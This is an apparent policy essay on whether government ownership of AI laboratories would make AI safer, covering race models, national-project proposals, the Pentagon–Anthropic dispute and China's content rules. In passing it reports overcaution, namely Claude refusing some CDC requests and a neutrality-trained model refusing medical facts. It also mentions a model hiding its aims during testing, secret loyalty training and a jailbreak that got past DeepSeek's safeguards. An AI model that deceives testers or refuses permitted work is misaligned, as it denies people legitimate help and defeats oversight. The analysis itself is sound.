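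Chinese officials had a personal reason to care about these figures, because their superiors judged them by results. In *Race to Safety*, Shi and Xi found that deaths in one city tended to rise and fall with deaths in other cities in the same province, where rival officials were competing with that city's officials. Officials in such a system may try only as hard as their rivals do.

Few of these studies measure harm to people outside the industry, which is the main worry about AI. Britain's nationalised coal industry caused such harm in October 1966, when a heap of mining waste slid down a hillside onto the Welsh village of Aberfan and killed 144 people, 116 of them children. The National Coal Board, which had run the country's mines since 1947, had piled the waste on top of a spring. Local officials had warned the board about the danger to the school below, but it did not act in time, even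 though the state owned the mines and the villagers were voters. A public inquiry blamed the board, but nobody was prosecuted.

### What took the place of profit

NASA has no shareholders, yet its managers were in a hurry in January 2003, when the space shuttle Columbia launched. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the shuttle's left wing. Columbia broke apart on its way home on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. The independent board that investigated the accident concluded that NASA's culture had as much to do with it as the foam.

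NASA had promised to launch a section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004. The station was far over budget, and the agency needed to meet the date to recover its credibility with Congress and the White House. Managers received a screensaver that counted down to the deadline. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, including one three months before, and managers had come to see these strikes as a maintenance problem because the shuttles had returned safely. When engineers asked for pictures of Columbia's wing in orbit, managers did not pursue the requests.

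At NASA, political credit for meeting deadlines had much the same effect as sales can have in a company. Managers also had strong reasons to avoid an accident, since the whole country would see it and the agency would have to ground its shuttles, and they presumably cared about the astronauts' lives. But they underestimated the risk, and pressure to keep to the schedule discouraged them from investigating it.

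The American nuclear weapons complex worked in secret and under pressure to produce. The Atomic Energy Commission, and later the Department of Energy, owned and inspected the factories and set their safety rules, while contractors ran most of them for a fee. In December 1949 operators at Hanford, a plutonium site in Washington State, deliberately released a large amount of radioactive iodine in a military experiment. People living downwind didn't learn of it until 1986. Rocky Flats, a plutonium factory near Denver, had serious fires in 1957 and 1969. The FBI raided the site in 1989, and its contractor, Rockwell, later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million.

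Outsiders had few ways to make the government obey. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that Ohio could not fine the Department of Energy for past pollution at a uranium plant, and Congress had to change the law on hazardous waste before states could impose such fines. An outside safety board created by Congress in 1988 could only make recommendations. Estimates of the remaining cleanup costs have passed $500 billion.

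The weapons complex doesn't show what happens when profit disappears altogether, because Rockwell and the other contractors earned fees. In 1989 the energy secretary, James Watkins, ordered that at least half of their bonuses depend on safety, health and the environment, which suggests that production had counted for too much. But some supporters of a national AI laboratory have a very similar arrangement in mind, since Los Alamos belongs to the same complex.

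The US Navy has done much better with a dangerous technology under public ownership. It has run reactors on submarines and ships since 1955 and has reported no reactor accident. A single office approves the designs, trains the crews and remains responsible for each reactor until the end of its life. The head of that office serves for eight years, longer than most of the politicians who might press for faster work. The office largely regulates itself, so self-regulation can work when the people in charge stay long enough to answer for their decisions. The Navy has also had decades of experience with similar reactors.

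### What carries over to AI

Safe practice is mostly well understood in water supply, mining and nuclear power, so studies of these industries measure whether owners follow it. An AI laboratory has some comparable duties, such as guarding its model weights, running the tests it has promised and reporting incidents. There is little reason to expect state ownership to improve performance on these duties. Judging by public waterworks, it might make performance slightly worse, unless a separate regulator could stop a release.

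Nobody has an established method for ensuring that a very capable model does what its developer intends, so a laboratory could follow every rule and still release a dangerous model. A laboratory that didn't need quarterly revenue could more easily wait for better methods, but someone would still have to invent them. In the economic model, private managers have a stronger incentive to invent them when somebody pays for the result, while the research on mission suggests that committed staff might do so without that payment. Neither theory can predict how quickly anyone would solve a problem this new.

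Small accidents may also be a less useful warning in AI. Hausman's argument about reactors assumes that the risk of disaster rises and falls with everyday malfunctions, so an owner who prevents costly shutdowns also makes disaster less likely. An AI company has commercial reasons to correct a model that makes obvious mistakes. But a model that hid its aims during testing might satisfy customers until it caused serious harm, so neither lost sales nor complaints from voters would push its owner to look for the fault. Each harmless release could make managers more confident, as the harmless foam strikes did at NASA.

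It is also hard to hold officials responsible for preventing a catastrophe that has no precedent. Chinese city officials and their superiors could see how many miners died in the city, but an official in charge of an AI laboratory would have no similar figure for disasters prevented. Until something went badly wrong, voters and ministers would judge the laboratory by what they could see, such as its costs, release dates and the usefulness of its models.

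A publicly owned laboratory could also underestimate the danger. Suppose that officials give the public's loss half of its full weight, well above the 20 per cent needed in the example of the $2 billion delay, but believe that waiting would cut the chance of disaster by 0.03 percentage points when the true figure is 0.1. They would value the delay at $1.5 billion, less than it costs, and release the model, just as the private company would. To correct that mistake, the laboratory would need good tests, outsiders who could see the results, and engineers who could insist on further checks without risking their careers.

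## Would public ownership slow the race?

A developer that delays a release loses a few months' sales, and it may also lose its lead if a rival uses the time to overtake it. People who study AI risk often blame this pressure, known as race dynamics, more than profit itself for inadequate safety work. Even a greedy company could make its customers wait while it ran more tests if it had no competitors, and two charities competing to be first might both skip the tests. In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its promise to hold back dangerous models by making an exception for cases where a competitor had released something comparable.

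If rivalry is the problem, one remedy is to merge the rivals. Competition law would normally stop a private buyer from doing this, which leaves the state to do it. This is a reason to nationalise the whole industry, but it gives little support to nationalising only one company.

### A model of racing teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this pressure as a contest to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

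Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are n teams and none knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ. Winning instead of losing is worth the team's safety level times its enmity. But one time in n, the team would have won anyway, and lowering safety only makes its AI more dangerous. These effects balance when safety equals µ divided by the product of enmity and n, or 1 if that figure exceeds 1.

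With two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5. Cutting that level by 0.01 would raise a team's chance of winning by one percentage point, a gain worth 0.005, but the extra danger would bring an equal loss. Neither team gains by changing its level, so both stay at 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. The table applies the paper's formulas to other cases, keeping µ at 1.

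| Teams | Enmity | Risk if no capabilities are known | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if all capabilities are known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this model, disaster becomes more likely with more teams, more hostility between them and, more surprisingly, more information about each other's capability. When every team knows the others' capability, the leading team can be only as safe as its lead allows. Five teams drawn at random tend to be close together, with an average lead of one sixth, so when hostility is at its maximum the leader's average safety is also one sixth.

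The results depend heavily on µ, which measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. If µ were 2 instead of 1, two hostile teams that knew nothing of each other's capabilities would choose complete safety.

A single team in this model would always choose complete safety, because it has no rivals. The model's case for a merger rests on two assumptions, that precautions have no downside for a team except weakening its position against rivals, and that any team can achieve complete safety if it wants to. But NASA hurried with the space shuttle even though it had no competitor, and nobody yet has a method that would make a very capable AI completely safe. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes every team would suffer equally from a disaster. A company that expected others to bear most of the harm would be less careful than the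 teams in the model.

The model doesn't include profit, so five hostile state laboratories would behave exactly like five hostile companies. Ownership matters in the model only if it changes the number of teams or how hostile they are to each other. Suppose a merger turned five moderately hostile developers (enmity 0.5) into one American and one Chinese project that were bitterly hostile (enmity 1). The risk would fall from 60 to 50 per cent if capabilities were unknown, but stay at about 67 per cent if everyone knew them. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how extra hostility could cancel the benefit of having fewer competitors.

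### When rivals can respond to each other

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its level of safety once. Real developers can speed up or slow down when they see what a rival does. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a race of this kind between two companies. In their model, safety research advances at a steady rate. If AI gets ahead of it, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible, and usually becomes more likely as the gap grows.

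The companies race when the danger is low and hold back out of self-interest when it is high enough, even if no government tells them to. At levels in between, either outcome can last, so a company may race only because it expects the other to. Faster safety research and more patient owners both make restraint more likely.

In the newer model, secrecy makes restraint harder, because a company that can hide its progress can build a large lead before its rival responds. Information was harmful in the older model, where teams could use it only to decide how much risk to take, but companies in the newer model can also use it to check that the other is still holding back. The newer model is a better guide to inspections, which happen repeatedly.

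Other theorists are less hopeful. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), competitors race no matter how large the shared disaster would be, because they would lose so much by coming second. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, companies earn profits continuously and there is no finish line. Much therefore depends on whether the first developer of a very powerful AI would gain a lasting advantage, which nobody knows.

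Fudenberg and Koh offer one argument for public ownership that doesn't depend on merging the companies. They model companies that ignore harm to outsiders, and note that restraint would be easier if the companies took any of that harm into account. A public owner might do so, but it would also need patience, which a minister facing an election may lack.

### One public company among private rivals

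If the American government bought only OpenAI, the company would have as many competitors as before. It could spend three more months on testing, but Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI could use those months to overtake it. The government would then own a company that was losing customers and researchers, and would have a good reason to tell it to hurry. Schneier and Sanders's plan to take over two of the five developers has the same weakness.

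The government could slow those rivals with licences. The slowdown would then come from the licences, which the government could have issued without buying any companies.

### One project for the whole country

Merging every American developer into one project would go much further. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined the idea in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, which the research organisation Forethought published in 2024 and updated in 2025. They expected one project to reduce racing at home, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside it could still compete for computing power and promotion, and regulation could restrain separate companies without a merger. Competition also does some good, because companies examine each other's models for faults and publish safety research to look responsible.

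The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling the country's computing power in one big public project could speed up American development, and a larger lead would give the project more time to pause when its models became dangerous. But the project might be slow and bureaucratic. China might merge its own developers in response, try harder to steal American models, or even blockade Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. The politics could also make a pause less likely, because a government that had taken over the industry to beat China would find it awkward to announce that it was stopping work for six months.

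Security would probably improve, since one project would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the intelligence agencies. With several laboratories, a thief needs to steal from only one. If three laboratories each had a 20 per cent chance of losing their model weights, and the thefts were independent, the chance of at least one theft would be 49 per cent. However, a single national project would be a more attractive target, and foreign governments might attack it earlier and with more resources. Hadshar and Davidson think a single project would do more to keep models away from weaker thieves than from China.

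The main worry about a single national project is that it would concentrate power. No rival would have both the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct. Its managers would have less reason to sell their best models to the public, and they would work closely with a government that already controls the army and the police. A small group could secretly train the models to be loyal to it, and few outsiders would be able to detect this. To limit these risks, the government could let many companies adapt and sell the project's models, or forbid the project to lobby politicians. But it could later repeal those rules, whereas private competitors have to keep selling good models to survive.

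Hadshar and Davidson call the overall effect very unclear. Their best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They would rather work on making either arrangement safer than argue for one.

One reply is that every additional project adds another chance of disaster. If five projects each had a 5 per cent chance of losing control of a model, and their failures were independent, the chance that at least one failed would be 23 per cent. This is a serious objection if one failure would ruin everyone. But five projects can also try five approaches to safety, and those that chose the wrong approach could copy one that worked, an option a single project would not have.

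The case for a merger also depends on how likely AI is to escape human control. Hadshar and Davidson put that risk below 10 per cent, lower than many of their colleagues do. Someone who put it at 50 per cent might accept a great deal of concentrated power to reduce it by a fifth. Yet Barnett and Scher, who are far more pessimistic, still rate the risk of losing control as high under an American national project, and expect a greater risk of war than if companies carried on as they are. They prefer an internationally agreed halt. Even people who fear AI most would therefore find a merger hard to justify unless it came with some way to restrain China.

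Hadshar and Davidson admit that they may be wrong to expect regulation to work. Events in June 2026 partly support their expectation, since the American government delayed the release of two developers' new models without merging any companies. But it did not delay training, so the race inside the laboratories could continue.

### Brakes on a national project

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether America should merge its developers, but asks how a merged project could be made safer. Her answer has seven parts:

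- regular reports on what the models can do, with protected channels for staff who disagree
- rules for pausing
- a board with binding powers
- internal auditors and a separate team that estimates the risk
- an office that follows foreign progress and plans for crises
- research into ways of checking compliance with a treaty
- limits on using AI to speed up AI research

Under the pause rules, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run at once. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, and eventually from the board. Before each important stage, such as starting to train a model or using it inside the project, the technical teams would have to argue, with evidence, that going ahead was safe, and a large majority of the board would have to agree. This is a good rule because a divided board would stop the project by default, whereas at most companies the chief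 executive can carry on if the board is divided.

Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that convincing evidence may not exist for very advanced models, in which case the project would have to wait. She sees one clear advantage over private companies: a single project could set one standard for pausing without the risk that a less careful American competitor would profit from it. A Chinese competitor could still profit from a pause.

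Making the project obey would be harder. Congress would give the board its powers by law, and the members would be civilians with technical expertise. She suggests that the president nominate them and the Senate confirm them, much as they do for the board that oversees safety at America's nuclear weapons plants. But the nuclear board can only make recommendations. A president who thought China was about to win could appoint more compliant members or ask Congress to change the law, and few voters would know enough about a secret project to object.

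Staff who went to Congress might not be protected either. Existing law covers contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to prove before anything has gone wrong. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes protecting anyone who reasonably believed that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely. Whistleblowers would be among the public's best protections, since there would be no rival laboratories to notice misconduct.

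### The Manhattan Project after Germany's defeat

America has already run one secret race of this kind, to build the atomic bomb, largely because its scientists feared that Germany would get one first. By the end of 1944, American investigators had learned that the Germans were nowhere near a bomb, and Germany surrendered in May 1945. Under the model of racing teams, the United States should then have slowed down and taken every precaution. Instead, the Manhattan Project tested a bomb in July, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, later testified that its staff had never worked harder to speed things up than after the German surrender. The physicist Joseph Rotblat had left once he learned that there was no German bomb to fear, but almost all his colleagues stayed.

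The comparison is imperfect because the United States was still at war with Japan and expected many deaths if it invaded. President Truman also wanted the test done in time for his meeting with Stalin at Potsdam. The project had lost its original rival but gained other purposes. An AI project founded to beat China would have even more purposes beyond the race, since its models could be used to make money, cure diseases and guide weapons whether or not China was still competing.

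Manhattan Project scientists who wanted a different course had no power to insist on it. The Interim Committee, which advised the president on atomic policy, consulted four physicists but gave them no vote, and other scientists' objections to using the bomb on Japan had no effect. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore make technical experts full members of her proposed board. She also notes that several of the project's scientists later blamed its haste on mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress, so she would separate the people who assess China's progress from those building the AI, who might exaggerate it to justify moving faster.

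States can stop dangerous projects, sometimes even when a rival hasn't. In 1969 President Nixon ended America's biological weapons programme. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons, then secretly expanded its own programme in laboratories that nobody had the right to inspect.

### A project of several states

A joint international project could reduce the number of competing countries as well as companies. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the American government, allied democracies and the leading companies, similar to the one that built the F-35 fighter. The companies would still earn profits. Belfield's rankings, which are one person's judgement, place this plan above both private companies and a purely American project on criteria including safety, legitimacy and the risk of misuse,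 but rate it the least feasible of the three.

The United States would probably make the final decisions. Allies could object and, if that failed, leave. Their leaving would be a real threat because a Dutch company makes machines that advanced chip factories need, and a Taiwanese company makes most of the chips. But it would take effect slowly, since chips already in American data centres would keep running. Asian allies that rely on American troops would also hesitate to leave.

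Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* gives the allies firmer rights. It bases the project on Intelsat, which several countries created in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to settle ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. The other eight founders would have 15 per cent of the votes between them, so the United States would only just reach two thirds even if they all supported it.

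A general safety policy would need two thirds of the votes, but starting a training run is not on the list of major decisions. The allies' main check on training would be physical switches, available to the leaders of every founding country, that could shut down the project's data centres without a court or a vote. Half of those data centres would be outside the United States. The plan's author doubts that Washington would accept this arrangement, and suggests that each country might instead be able to destroy only its own share of the chips.

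Neither plan would necessarily end the race with China. Belfield thinks a joint project with China is neither feasible nor desirable because of the risk of espionage. Forethought would let China join, but not as a founder. If China refused, the allies would have a larger lead and China would have a stronger reason to catch up. But Belfield argues that an allied project might frighten China less than an American one, because it would be hard to prepare a surprise attack without some of the partners finding out.

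### Slowing down without owning the companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development so that safety research could catch up. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported him, so the heads of four of the five frontier companies backed the call. More than 1,300 computer scientists had also signed a letter asking the American government to support international work on the tools needed to control the pace. The chief executives may be sincere, but a company gives up very little by saying that everyone should slow down, and Anthropic's own voluntary wait between models is only 14 days. A law like the one Amodei outlined in November could hold every American company to the same pace.

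Public ownership of American AI companies could not bind China. Altman suggested that the American and Chinese governments could settle the matter in "a one-page document", but *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026), which quotes him, is much less optimistic. The two countries had held no official talks on AI since 2024, when they declared that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to resume talks, but after many delays their officials had to fit AI into a meeting about trade.

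In late September the American and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments describing the dialogue as a way to exchange views on risks and benefits. Neither quoted passage mentions a limit on training or releasing models. After the presidents met again in November, America's treasury secretary said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no written statement that included this.

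The American and Chinese governments have held talks without owning their AI companies. The talks have not yet slowed AI development, but they may still be useful. Former American officials told Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that the talks could give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and weaknesses. If each side knew more about the other, it would be less likely to race against an imaginary lead. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a more ambitious idea, in which the United States would pause frontier development for a month once AI reached agreed thresholds and invite other countries to negotiate treaties.

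Any agreement to slow down would need a way to catch cheating, which is harder with AI than with nuclear weapons. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but a forbidden training run leaves no such trace in a data centre. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a national laboratory to work on the problem, perhaps by building controls into the chips. She notes that America and the Soviet Union jointly tested ways to monitor nuclear explosions in 1988, while they were still rivals.

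Public ownership would only partly help to slow the race. If the American government owned every AI laboratory in the country, it could order them all to pause on the same day, though a licensing law could give it the same power. It would still have to convince China that they had stopped. Belfield warns that a national project could hide a training run more easily than a project with several partners, so a secret state laboratory might make an agreement harder to reach.

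## Whose values would a government-owned model follow?

Schneier and Sanders expect publicly owned models to follow democratic values instead of corporate profits. But voters would influence the models indirectly. They would elect a legislature, the legislature would create an agency or commission, and that body's staff would write the specification and train the model on it. At each stage, the public's wishes could get lost, or an official could replace them with those of the government of the day.

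### From a vote to a trained model

Elections reveal little about what people want from a model, because voters choose a party, not a position on each issue. Suppose voters fall into five equal groups and care about three possible uses of a public model: aiming autonomous weapons, searching surveillance data on Americans, and writing political advertisements. One party would permit all three uses, and the other would forbid all three. Each group votes for the party it agrees with on at least two of them.

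| Group | Weapons | Surveillance | Advertisements | Votes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Permit | Permit | Forbid | Permit |
| B | Permit | Forbid | Permit | Permit |
| C | Forbid | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| D | Forbid | Forbid | Forbid | Forbid |
| E | Forbid | Forbid | Forbid | Forbid |

The permissive party wins by three groups to two, even though on each use, taken separately, three of the five groups oppose its position. Political scientists call this Ostrogorski's paradox. Real voters also consider taxes, prices and immigration, so a model's specification would rarely decide their votes.

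The winning party would then probably pass a law in general terms, such as one requiring the model to be politically neutral. A commission would have to decide what neutrality means when someone asks about abortion. The model could decline to answer, set out both sides, or give only medical and legal facts. Agency staff would turn the commission's choice into sample answers and instructions for graders. Training adds further errors. For example, a model that has learned to avoid taking sides on abortion may also refuse to say which medicines can cause a miscarriage.

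The public's wishes would pass from voters to the legislature, then to the commission, to the staff and finally to the trained model. If each of these four steps preserved those wishes on 90 per cent of contested questions, and no later step corrected an earlier mistake, the model would follow the public on about 66 per cent. A private company's model also goes through the last two steps, from managers to staff and from staff to model, and its managers have no duty to start from what voters want.

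The government of the day can intervene most easily in the middle of the chain, where it can appoint new commissioners or reinterpret a vague word without a vote in the legislature. Citizens would find such changes hard to notice unless the agency published both its specification and its instructions to graders.

### The order on "woke" AI

In July 2025 President Trump used the government's buying power to influence what models say. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Most voters would probably approve of both, but the only ideological dogma the order names is "diversity, equity, and inclusion". The order responds to a real failure, an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures. Trump claimed to speak for the public when he announced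 it, saying they "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models" (Axios, *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars*, 2025).

Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* contrasts President Trump's order with President Biden's, in which Biden warned that AI could deepen existing inequities and asked for protection against discrimination. President Trump treats that concern with equity as bias. A public laboratory that took instructions from both presidents might have had to retrain its model in nearly the opposite direction within a few months, although public opinion can't have changed that much in that time.

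So far the order works mainly through paperwork. Developers can meet the neutrality principle by disclosing the judgements they have built into their models. The White House Office of Management and Budget's guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), restates that principle without the words about diversity. The office asks sellers for a usage policy, a summary of the model, help for users and a way to report biased answers. Agencies may ask for more, including the results of bias tests, but should avoid demanding the model's weights. Merve Hickok objected in Lawfare that sellers may evaluate themselves and that existing contracts get little scrutiny.

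The order would apply more extensively to a nationalised company. It counts wholly owned government corporations as agencies, and the Office of Management and Budget requires agencies to consider applying the principles to models they develop themselves. Agencies would have to document how they trained and tested such a model. The rule would not cover a company in which the state held half the shares. It would also exclude models for national security systems, though the budget office encourages agencies to apply the principles to those too. The guidance lapses in December 2027 unless the office extends it, and any president can replace the order by signing a new one.

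Officials have also been writing similar terms into contracts. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, drafted a clause letting agencies use a supplier's AI for any lawful government purpose. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) connects the clause with the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. By June the agency had withdrawn that broad licence, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). But it tightened the duty on neutrality. The March draft only required contractors to make commercial efforts to ensure that a model complied. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* notes that the June draft dropped this qualification.

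### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Department of War's dispute with Anthropic was about how the government could use a model, and only indirectly about its answers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and later received a special version with fewer restrictions. The agencies' terms of use allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

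In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The company gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and existing surveillance law was not written with AI in mind. On 24 February 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to serve the military without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to stop doing business with it.

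The government's best argument, which supporters of public ownership also make, is that elected officials should have the final say, not companies. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* adds that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but should not keep a private veto over lawful operations once it is part of military systems. The department was asking for freedom to act within laws that Congress can change. Anyone who thinks voters should control AI needs to explain why a company's founders should decide which lawful military uses are acceptable.

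The department also had practical worries. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company had told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call it in real time to get an exception to either restriction. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), citing press reports in the court record, identifies the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A commander can't easily rely on a tool if its supplier may object halfway through an operation. The Justice Department's lawyers argued that models are too large and opaque for the military to inspect as it would hardware, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and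 baseless'* (2026).

A developer's caution had already obstructed a civilian agency's work in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, America's public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to correct this, but a public health agency shouldn't need a company's help to ask about diseases. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign of malice or negligence.

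The evidence for calling Anthropic a security risk was much weaker than the argument about accountability. The company could not see the military's requests, change a model already in use or switch it off. Government lawyers eventually conceded that its technology was no riskier than any other opaque model. Amodei had told the department before the designation that he had no objection to the operation. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael told Amodei in an email about the contract that "we are very close here". Other agencies were soon discussing the use of Anthropic's new Mythos model.

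### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and the courts reached opposite results.

| | District court, California | Court of appeals, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the department, 2–1 |
| Law | A procurement law aimed at sabotage by adversaries | A broader supply chain law of 2018 |
| Was Anthropic a risk under it? | No | Yes, whatever its motives |
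| Why did the government act? | To punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Effect | Designation set aside | Designation stays in force |

The majority in Washington accepted that Anthropic probably had good intentions. It held that the risk under the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The company can't alter a deployed model, but it trains every new version, and the military will need new versions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover a contractor that openly enforces its own terms. As Bot Mutiny reports, she also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

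On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, it complains of "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because the court has overturned three major rulings in the executive's favour since 2018.

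If the government had owned Anthropic, Hegseth could have told the company's head to remove both restrictions. There would have been no contract to dispute and probably no lawsuit. The California ruling rests largely on the First Amendment, which stops the government from punishing a private company for its opinions. Under the amendment, the government can still choose its own message, and since a 2006 Supreme Court ruling, public employees have had little First Amendment protection for what they say as part of their jobs.

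Congress could put such restrictions into law, which would bind a state laboratory more firmly than Anthropic's contract bound the military. Until it does, the restrictions depend largely on the executive. For example, the Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but it is a departmental directive that a secretary can rewrite.

Private ownership also gave the public only limited protection. Michigan Public reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's punishment. Still, having several companies made open disagreement easier. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, a competitor. If they had all worked for the state, they would have been opposing their own employer.

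### What China's rules do to a model's answers

China has gone much further than the United States in controlling what models say, mostly without owning the developers. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering" and lists tools including model registration, purchasing, the allocation of computing power and party channels. Rules in force since August 2023 require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid them to produce content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system.

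A technical standard of February 2024 turned these duties into a test. The developer must compile at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of those that testers pick. The developer must also compile at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects that include China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of these. A model that avoids politics altogether would fail, so a company has to train its model to give acceptable answers.

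In a study published in 2026, the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and foreign models. DeepSeek's model and Baidu's Ernie Bot refused about a third of them, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3 per cent. When the Chinese models did answer, their replies tended to be shorter and less accurate. Responses differed more between Chinese and foreign models than between questions asked in Chinese and in English, so censored training text probably explains only part of the gap. The companies may also censor their models more than Chinese rules demand, to be safe.

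In September 2025, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Communist Party claims four times as often as American models did. The Center is part of a rival government, but its results agree with those of Pan and Xu. When the Center used a common trick to get around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. China's rules had made this model careful about politics without making it hard to misuse, which is a good reason to judge a model's values and its safety separately.

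Outsiders can sometimes reverse political training. DeepSeek publishes its weights, and in February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 model retrained to answer questions on forbidden subjects. If a democratic government published its own model's weights, citizens could do the same when a minister distorted the model, but criminals could also retrain it to remove its refusals.

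### Models that governments have already paid for

Schneier and Sanders point out that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories. All three have published language models, and the table mainly describes their early releases.

| | Apertus | ALIA | SEA-LION |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre | Barcelona Supercomputing Center, for Spain's government | AI Singapore, a national programme |
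| Public money | About 20 million Swiss francs for the wider initiative, plus computing time | Spanish and European Union funds, plus computing time | 70 million Singapore dollars for the wider programme |
| What is open | Weights, training data and code | Weights and training scripts | Weights |
| Source of its values | A charter written by the researchers | Little deliberate choice in the first large release, which only continued text | The developers and regional partners, often on top of a foreign company's model |
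| Safety tests | Toxicity, bias and harmful requests | Social bias | Toxicity in regional languages |

Apertus has the most explicit values. Its researchers wrote a charter of 11 articles that draws on Swiss traditions such as neutrality and consensus. During training, an existing scoring model graded answers to ordinary questions, and a language model graded answers on contested subjects against the charter. The team checked the charter in a small survey of Swiss residents. Neither Swiss voters nor parliament approved it, although the country holds several national referendums a year. Public universities owned the model, but a small group of experts chose its values, much as at a private company.

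A public developer can inherit values from the companies whose models it adapts. Singapore's public developer, AI Singapore, trained its first models from scratch but later found it cheaper to adapt models by Meta and Google. In November 2025 it released a model based on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chatbots are subject to China's content rules. Further training can change what such a model says about Taiwan or the Communist Party, but the developers first have to find out what values it already has.

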